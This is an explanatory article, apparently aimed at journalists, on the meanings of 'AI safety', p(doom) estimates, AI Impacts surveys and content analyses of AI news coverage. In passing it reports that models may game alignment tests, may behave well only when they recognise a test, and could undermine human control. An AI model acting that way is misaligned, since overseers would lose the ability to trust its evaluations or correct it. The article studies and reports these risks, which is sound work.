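Most people who worry about extinction use "AI safety" to mean preventing people from losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, uses it this way in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), where she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence about risk stays hidden. By risk, she means that AI systems could undermine human control or take control themselves. She says there are no settled methods for measuring this. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests.

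An older use comes from engineering. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. The robot might also try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous. Amodei and Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought that researchers could make more progress on such faults without invoking extreme scenarios. The two uses are still related. A robot that hides a mess satisfies its instructions without doing what anyone wanted, and a much more capable system with the same fault could be hard to stop.

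"Safety" can also mean protecting the people who use a product. In September 2025 Sam Altman wrote in a post called "Teen safety, freedom, and privacy" that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. The company planned to estimate users' ages, stop its chatbot from flirting with minors, and try to reach the parents of a minor who was thinking about suicide. Two years earlier Altman had signed the 22-word statement about extinction, so readers can't tell which danger a speaker means just from knowing who is speaking.

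Safety can also mean preventing misuse, where the user is responsible for the harm. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions to take as its models become more capable, had until then mainly addressed "high-stakes human misuse". They assess the model's own behaviour separately, and put the risk that it contributes to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".

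The distinction matters because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. A model that obeys every instruction poses little threat to its operators' control, but it would also obey someone who wants to make a biological weapon. To refuse such a person, a model must be able to disobey some instructions.

The remaining use, national security, overlaps with misuse but puts the state's interests first. Its best-known example is a change of name.

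### From Safety to Security in Britain

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

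It is hard to say how much changed apart from the name. In his written statement to Parliament (2025), Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported a similar comment from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair. But in Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, Kyle promised both that the work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus".

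When the UK's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name, its remit also changed somewhat. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explained that "safety" had a slightly wider scope, including misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society.

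The change of tone was clearer. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He went on to say that the economic growth he promised would be impossible without mitigating AI's risks, so his rejection of doomsayers doesn't necessarily mean the government had stopped worrying about loss of control. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include loss of control. Reporters can learn more about what the institute studies from its research than from its name.

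These categories are loose. A charity would probably call work against child sexual abuse images child safety, an AI company might call it preventing misuse, and Kyle classed it as security.

People also disagree about whether military work makes anyone safer. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, flagged the industry's turn to military customers as an emerging current harm. A defence minister might say the same work contributes to national security.

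### The dispute over the name

Researchers who study bias, surveillance, the treatment of data workers and similar harms usually call their field AI ethics. Much of this work sounds like safety research, but they have often avoided the word "safety" because of who uses it.

In a 2022 article for *WIRED*, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", Timnit Gebru argued that wealthy donors who feared a hostile superintelligence had funded OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety, and that these companies then joined the race to build the systems that do harm. She objected both to the research priorities and to how the reassuring word "safety" had helped companies raise money.

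Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current AI could do, including through ordinary chatbot errors. The article adds that criminals have used Claude, the company's chatbot, to commit fraud and to try to write malware. Those cases count against Anthropic if "safety" means preventing misuse, but they are little evidence of whether Claude would resist its operators.

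Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson addressed the dispute in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. They pointed out that the large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current systems. A company could therefore truthfully say it was spending more on safety or less, depending on which meaning of the word it used. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical work on models was not enough, and that researchers also had to study the people and institutions around the models.

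Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most direct argument about the name, a philosophical one, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They defend the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. This would include an audit for racial bias as well as research on superintelligence. They think two habits in the field conflict with this definition. Researchers and organisations tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, and they increasingly treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

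Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of safety it would be best to have, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They do not claim that everyone already uses the word in their sense. They argue that we should judge all efforts against harm from AI on their merits "rather than drawing arbitrary distinctions between them". Engineers' usual focus on failures does seem too narrow, since a face-recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute people.

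Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 review of published research, "AI safety for everyone", which found a great deal of peer-reviewed safety work on practical problems with current systems. They warned that tying the term "AI safety" to existential risk could exclude the people who do this work, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction scenarios against safety measures in general.

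There are also reasonable arguments for using the word narrowly. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might not get a second chance, whereas they can usually notice a biased hiring tool and replace it. The two problems also need different skills. Someone who donates to "AI safety" to prevent a takeover could end up funding a filter for rude language. Eliezer Yudkowsky and some others have responded by calling their concern "AI notkilleveryoneism", an ugly name that companies are unlikely to use in their publicity.

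I would favor the broad definition, which seems to me closer to plain English, if its defenders could also say how to divide the money.

Judging every project on its merits does not settle that, because the two camps disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight future people should have. Experiments can test the separate question of whether news about extinction also draws readers' attention away from present harms.

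### Low risk, but "not a safe AI company"

Two verdicts on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 look contradictory until one asks what each was about.

The first came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and dangers of AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three dangers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

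In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. When a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, its safety is very little evidence that a more capable model would be safe.

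The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

METR has judged a company's conclusion separately from its evidence before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original report. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

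The other verdict appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) says the complaint about pledges refers to February, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

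In its review, METR judged what a particular set of models might do as of July, while the statement's signatories judged how a company behaves and what it might build next. Both considered loss of control, but a model can be too weak to cause a catastrophe while its maker works hard on a stronger one. A headline that used either document to rebut the other would be wrong.

The signatories probably don't all mean the same thing by "safe" either. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed alongside Gary Marcus, who thinks human extinction from AI is unlikely. Émile Torres signed despite having attacked the funding of the nonprofit that organised the statement. Other signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Sarah Gardner, a co-founder of the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.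 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. As with the 22-word statement, people who would have disagreed about a longer text signed a short one.

Amodei had answered similar criticism a few weeks earlier, in an exchange that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed Anthropic's enormous computing deals, its spending on automated AI research and its weaker commitments to stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California AI law. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more if it stays at the frontier. Each could be right about his own examples, because much of Calvin's list was about the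 race to build more powerful AI, while much of Amodei's was about misuse and regulation.

A company can be safer than its competitors without being safe. In July the Future of Life Institute's index ranked Anthropic first among nine companies, with a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Four months later Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, signed the statement that Anthropic is not safe. The two judgments are consistent, because the top-ranked company can still have a poor grade. The index also grades "current harms" and "existential safety" separately, so a reporter who gives only the overall grade leaves out the distinction the two camps care about most.

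### "The company says its new model is safe"

Reporters often have to write a version of this sentence on the day of a release. It can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. The quoted sentences in the table are invented examples.

| What "safe" might mean | Evidence it would need | A clearer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People can keep the model under control | Tests of whether it acts against its operators and how much harm it could do; trials of the monitoring meant to catch it; a review by outsiders with good access | "The company says its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its operators, mainly because it lacks the ability." |
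| Criminals can't do much harm with it | Trials that compare what people achieve with and without the model; experts' attempts to get past its filters | "The company says its filters blocked 98 of 100 attempts by hired experts to get help with biological weapons." |
| It won't hurt the people who talk to it | Long test conversations with simulated children and people in distress; checks on age estimates; records of injuries after release | "The company says its chatbot directed test users who mentioned suicide to a helpline, but it tested only short conversations." |
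| It does its job reliably | Error rates on a named task, including under unfamiliar conditions | "The company says the model misread 12 of 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data." |

The claim about criminals depends on how the company releases the model. Filters on a company's own servers do not protect a model that anyone can download and alter. Mistral, a French company, releases its models this way and considers it a strength. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that customers can build in the controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. That is a fair point about power, but leaving the controls to customers doesn't stop a customer who is a criminal.

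A low average failure rate can hide a serious problem for users. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every million still does so 100 times a day. Reliability also depends on the task, and a model that reads X-rays well may be bad at checking drug doses.

The claim about control is the hardest to test, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists this as a limitation, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The claim also goes out of date quickly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones. If a reporter had asked him whether the company's latest model was safe,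 he could honestly have said yes, and readers would not have learned that he was worried about later models.

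## Reported probabilities and surveys of AI researchers

People who worry about AI often express their worry as a percentage called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven of these, from 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton's is 10 to 20 percent and Dario Amodei's is 10 to 25 percent. Ranking these figures can mislead readers, because "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

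### What a percentage has to specify

Readers need to know which outcome a speaker means, and headlines often misstate it. Under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People might survive a loss of control, so this is not a forecast of extinction. Academics make the same mistake. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which he defines more broadly than extinction. It covers every cause, and AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points.

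The deadline matters just as much. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10 percent, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* summarised the opinion of Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, as at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, with no deadline. Someone who means 10 percent *ever* is much less worried than someone who means 10 percent by 2036, because a risk of 10 percent per decade, if it never changed, would add up to about 65 percent over a century.

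Many estimates also depend on a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with this view thought a slowdown had a 50 percent chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent. Their overall estimate would be 40 percent, so a headline that gave the 70 percent figure without its condition would overstate their estimate by 30 percentage points.

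It is also unclear what the number measures. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, anyone can check such forecasts by counting how many of a hundred such days were wet. Nobody can do this with human extinction, so a p(doom) is a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the speaker would bet if the bet could be settled. Splitting the estimate into steps can at least show where people disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits it into four component probabilities, but the economists who wrote it knew of no expert estimates for any of them. They also cite a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which experts fell into two camps, those who think of AI as a tool that people can control and those who think of it as an agent that they can't. Much of the gap between a very low p(doom) and a very high one may come from this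 difference, which the percentage doesn't reveal.

### The newest surveys

A survey removes some of these problems, because everyone answers the same question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Nobody can convert this policy preference into a probability of extinction, because a researcher might want a slowdown for another reason, such as unemployment.

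The best-known surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", gives the results of a 2024 survey. The page describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 respondents for the project's 2023 survey, so reporters should not repeat the claim. Researchers still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark.

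*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024 that did not ask for probabilities. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

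O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. It does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. But it is a ranking, so it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could see a 10 percent chance of extinction and still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already here. No worry got more than 11 percent of the answers, and "alignment and control", at 4 percent, was counted separately from extinction. So it would be wrong to report that 97 percent of AI researchers are not worried about extinction.

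### What AI Impacts asked in 2022 and 2023

For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two top machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in January 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in October 2025.

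Both surveys asked about catastrophe in two ways. One question asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also received one randomly chosen version of a more direct question. All the versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances", and in the control version it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, which was the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The table gives the 2023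 results from the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Question in 2023 | People who answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
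| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Fewer people answered these questions in 2022. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome had 559 responses, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14 percent, and 48 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The general version had 149 responses and a median of 5 percent, and the control version had 162 responses and a median of 10 percent.

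In both years, the control version got a higher median than the general version, even though it should be no more probable. If people fail to control an AI and it wipes them out, an advance in AI has caused their extinction, so the control version is one way the general version could come true. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the catastrophe easier to believe in.

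Researchers also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general version ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what humans have written. A reporter who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) may therefore be repeating the AI Impacts survey without showing how much the researchers disagreed.

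### "Half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction"

This popular claim comes from the 2022 survey, where two results could support it. In the first, 48 percent of 559 people gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. In the second, the median answer to the question about our inability to control AI was 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 answers were 10 percent or higher. Versions of the claim that mention our inability to control AI fit the second result better.

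A sample of 162 is small but can still give a rough estimate. Chance alone could move a result of 50 percent by about 8 points in either direction. AI Impacts assigned versions of the question at random to fit more questions into a short survey, so the other respondents never saw this one, though critics have sometimes assumed they skipped it. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, at least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of each of the two types of question.

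The more serious loss is in the outcome, because nobody in either survey gave a probability for extinction alone. The control version includes disempowerment, and the other question mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace concedes in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the probability people placed on literal extinction, that there is some evidence the fraction is low, and that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading shorthand.

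The claim also leaves out the median. In the survey, 48 percent of respondents gave a chance of 10 percent or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, 52 percent gave less, and the median answer was 5 percent. A journalist could have reported just as accurately that half of researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less, which would have sounded much less frightening.

The figure is also out of date. A year later, when nearly five times as many people answered, the share had fallen from 48 percent to 38 percent. Journalists could still write "half" by citing the control version, where 51 percent of 661 people gave at least 10 percent in 2023, but they would then have to mention disempowerment. An accurate sentence would be: "In a 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome."

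"At least" matters there because many people who answer such questions choose round numbers, so a good number of them probably wrote exactly 10. Grace and colleagues write "at least" in their abstract but "greater than" in one passage about the same results. "Greater than" must be a slip, because no more than half of the answers can be above the median of 10 percent. Another common mistake is to confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience quoted the general version's description of the outcome in full, including disempowerment, but called the 5 percent median the mean, which was actually 16.2 percent.

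### Objections to the surveys

The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how large the effect might be if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. For example, 20 out of 100 researchers might see at least a 10 percent risk. If 30 percent of these 20 reply, and 10 percent of the other 80, there will be six worried respondents and eight unworried ones. Then 43 percent of respondents would be worried, compared with 20 percent of all 100 researchers. The response rate in this example is 14 percent, close to the real one, so the real rate is compatible with a bias of this size.

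Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the respondents were unusually worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey paid respondents about $50. Around 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people seem to have quit because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

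This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent (the figure in Christiano's example), because that share could be too high even if the median were right. We also can't tell from it what the 85 percent who never replied would have written.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate, which they put at 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, which matches the 4,260 people in the final analysis out of 99,516 invited. Reporters who compare response rates need to check that both count respondents the same way.

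O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the people running the survey care about existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, which critics accuse of distracting from present harms. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Readers should know about the connection, but it doesn't show anything wrong with the answers.

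**Survey answers depend on how the question is worded**, which is why AI Impacts asks several versions of its questions. The most striking example is about automation rather than extinction. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that they would be able to do every *occupation* until 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

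An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute raises the further possibility that people who write "5 percent" simply mean "unlikely". When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates were almost a million times lower. Grace answers that anyone who believed in a tiny risk could have written 0 or 1, that many respondents wrote numbers well above 5, and that as far as she knows the effect has been seen only once. Her points make it doubtful that most AI researchers were out by a factor of a million, but they don't show that researchers can tell a 5 percent risk from a 2 percent one.

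Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but might lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape AI. They cite a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in the same tournament gave 3 percent. Both figures are below the 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey, as one would expect, because the tournament asked only about extinction and set an earlier deadline.

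A good record on short-term questions doesn't settle who is right about extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at a separate group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate, but benchmark scores a year ahead are much easier to predict than extinction.

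Grace replies to this objection that the numbers are rough estimates, useful mainly for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys do show that some researchers are worried, and that worry and optimism often go together. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

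The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 percent to an adapted version of the general question before the talk began.

### Ten answers and three headlines

Suppose a reporter asks ten researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 90 percent.

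| Calculation | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median: halfway between the fifth and sixth answers | 5% | "AI researchers put risk of extinction at 5 percent" |
| Mean: the answers add up to 160, divided by ten | 16% | "AI researchers see a one-in-six chance of extinction, on average" |
| Share at 10% or more: four people out of ten | 40% | "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction" |

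All three calculations are correct, but they are sensitive to different answers. If the most worried researcher changed their answer from 90 percent to 50, the mean would fall to 12 percent, while the median and the share who said at least 10 percent would stay the same. If the person who said 10 percent had said 9, that share would drop from 40 percent to 30, the mean would barely change and the median would stay the same. The share would also be 30 percent if a reporter wrote "more than 10 percent" instead of "at least 10 percent".

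The mean makes the worst headline here because it suggests that a typical researcher thinks the risk is about one in six. Only one person, who said 15 percent, gave an answer close to that. The median is better, but it doesn't show that two people answered 30 and 90 percent, and they may be the most interesting to interview. With only ten answers, a journalist can describe them all: "Six of the ten researchers put the risk at 5 percent or less, but one put it at 90."

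## What studies of news articles have measured

To find out what newspapers usually emphasise, researchers use content analysis, which means sorting many articles by fixed rules and counting the results. Some researchers describe news about AI as uncritical and led by the industry, others as increasingly alarmed, and others as fairly cautious. These findings seem to contradict each other mostly because the researchers counted different articles and measured different things. Those who measured existential risk separately found it in only a small share of the coverage.

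### How a content analysis works

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had people code their articles by hand, which makes the steps easy to follow.

The study covers the 208 articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. The paper is dated 2026, but the coverage it describes is more than four years old and ended five months before ChatGPT came out.

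Next they wrote a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every article, with rules for answering them. It had 40 variables, including whether costs or benefits dominated and whom the article cited. Three graduate students practised on examples and then coded the articles.

The researchers also had to check that different coders gave the same answers. Counting how often two coders agree isn't enough, because on a rare subject they will mostly agree by answering "no". Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds existential risk in ten, but only five of those articles are the same. They agree on 90 articles and disagree on 10. Two people who each picked ten articles at random would disagree on only 18 on average. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares these two amounts of disagreement. Here it is 1 − 10/18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better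 than chance. The students' scores were generally above 0.80.

Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. But nearly half of the articles came from the *Journal*, which was by far the most positive of the three newspapers. With each newspaper weighted equally, the figures would have been about 42 and 40 percent.

In larger studies, software does most of the coding, and the researchers code a sample by hand to see how often the software is correct.

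### Coding one paragraph

Here is an invented news item:

> The chief executive of Northgate warned on Tuesday that advanced AI could "slip out of human hands" within ten years. The company also launched an AI assistant for hospitals, which it says will shorten waiting times. A nurses' union said the software had already given patients wrong advice about their medicines.

| Question in the codebook | Possible answers | What the coder has to decide |
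|---|---|---|
| Does it mention existential risk? | Yes or no | Whether losing control is enough, since the executive doesn't say that anyone will die |
| Do costs or benefits dominate? | Costs, or neither | Whether to count the claims (two costs, one benefit) or judge the overall impression |
| What harm did the assistant do? | Misinformation, system failure or over-reliance | Whether the problem is the wrong advice, the faulty software or the patients' trust in it |
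| Who are the sources? | Industry, and either activists or "other" | Whether a union that criticises a product is an activist group |

A good codebook specifies answers to most of these questions in advance so that coders agree, but other answers can also be reasonable. Two teams using different codebooks could each code this item with perfect consistency and still disagree about whether it is a story about existential risk.

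Results also depend on whether a study counts articles or sentences. This article mentions a loss of control, but only one in three of its sentences does. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed only sentences that explicitly mention AI. That rule would keep the warning and the product launch. It would drop the nurses' complaint, which describes the only harm in the item that has already happened, because the complaint refers to "the software".

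### Before ChatGPT

The idea that AI coverage is uncritical comes mostly from older research. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviews that research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study from the institute, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60 percent of British news articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A Canadian team found that news organisations in Canada treated AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies and found that most reported a strong increase in coverage, "largely positive evaluations" and an emphasis on economics.

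Worry about AI isn't new, however. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside growing hope for uses such as healthcare. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) studied 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone had become slightly more negative over time and that coverage had declined after 2018. They grouped articles by which words occurred together, a method that mostly identifies subjects, such as "AI and healthcare", and is less good at showing what journalists said about them.

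Nguyen is also one of the three researchers who studied the American dailies, whose coverage was sober by the period they chose. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grand predictions, though most articles contained neither. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses. Vicsek and colleagues found the threat to humanity's existence in just "a few articles". A separate code for unforeseen risks, or a "run-away train", applied to 9 percent of articles, some of which may have been about losing control. The term "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and when it did, it was usually in criticism of unrealistic visions.

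So these newspapers were cautious about AI mainly because they doubted that it worked very well. Extinction warnings are based on nearly the opposite assumption, that AI will work extremely well.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. To study what the general public was reading, they used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, and left out sites that require a subscription. Their final sample had 5,846 articles that mention AI. The abstract says media attention rose tenfold, but in the results the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over six times as many. Even this increase may be exaggerated, because they found the articles through Google, which seems to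 favour recent pages.

They then used a program that labels words by the type of situation they call up, which linguists call a semantic frame (a narrower idea than Entman's frames). The word "warn" calls up a speaker and a danger. After ChatGPT's release, the share of labels that were warnings tripled. The share of articles with any language about danger rose less, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. But there were so many more articles that the number with such language went from about 300 to about 2,260. A regular reader would have seen far more talk of danger even if the percentage had not changed.

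Two coders read 400 of the sentences with such language, half from each period, to identify the danger. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 percent. In the remaining sentences, AI might be helping to fight a danger, for example, or the writer might balance risks and benefits.

Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud. Very broad or unspecified threats, such as "AI risks" with no explanation of which risks, also became more common, rising from 13 to 28 percent by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

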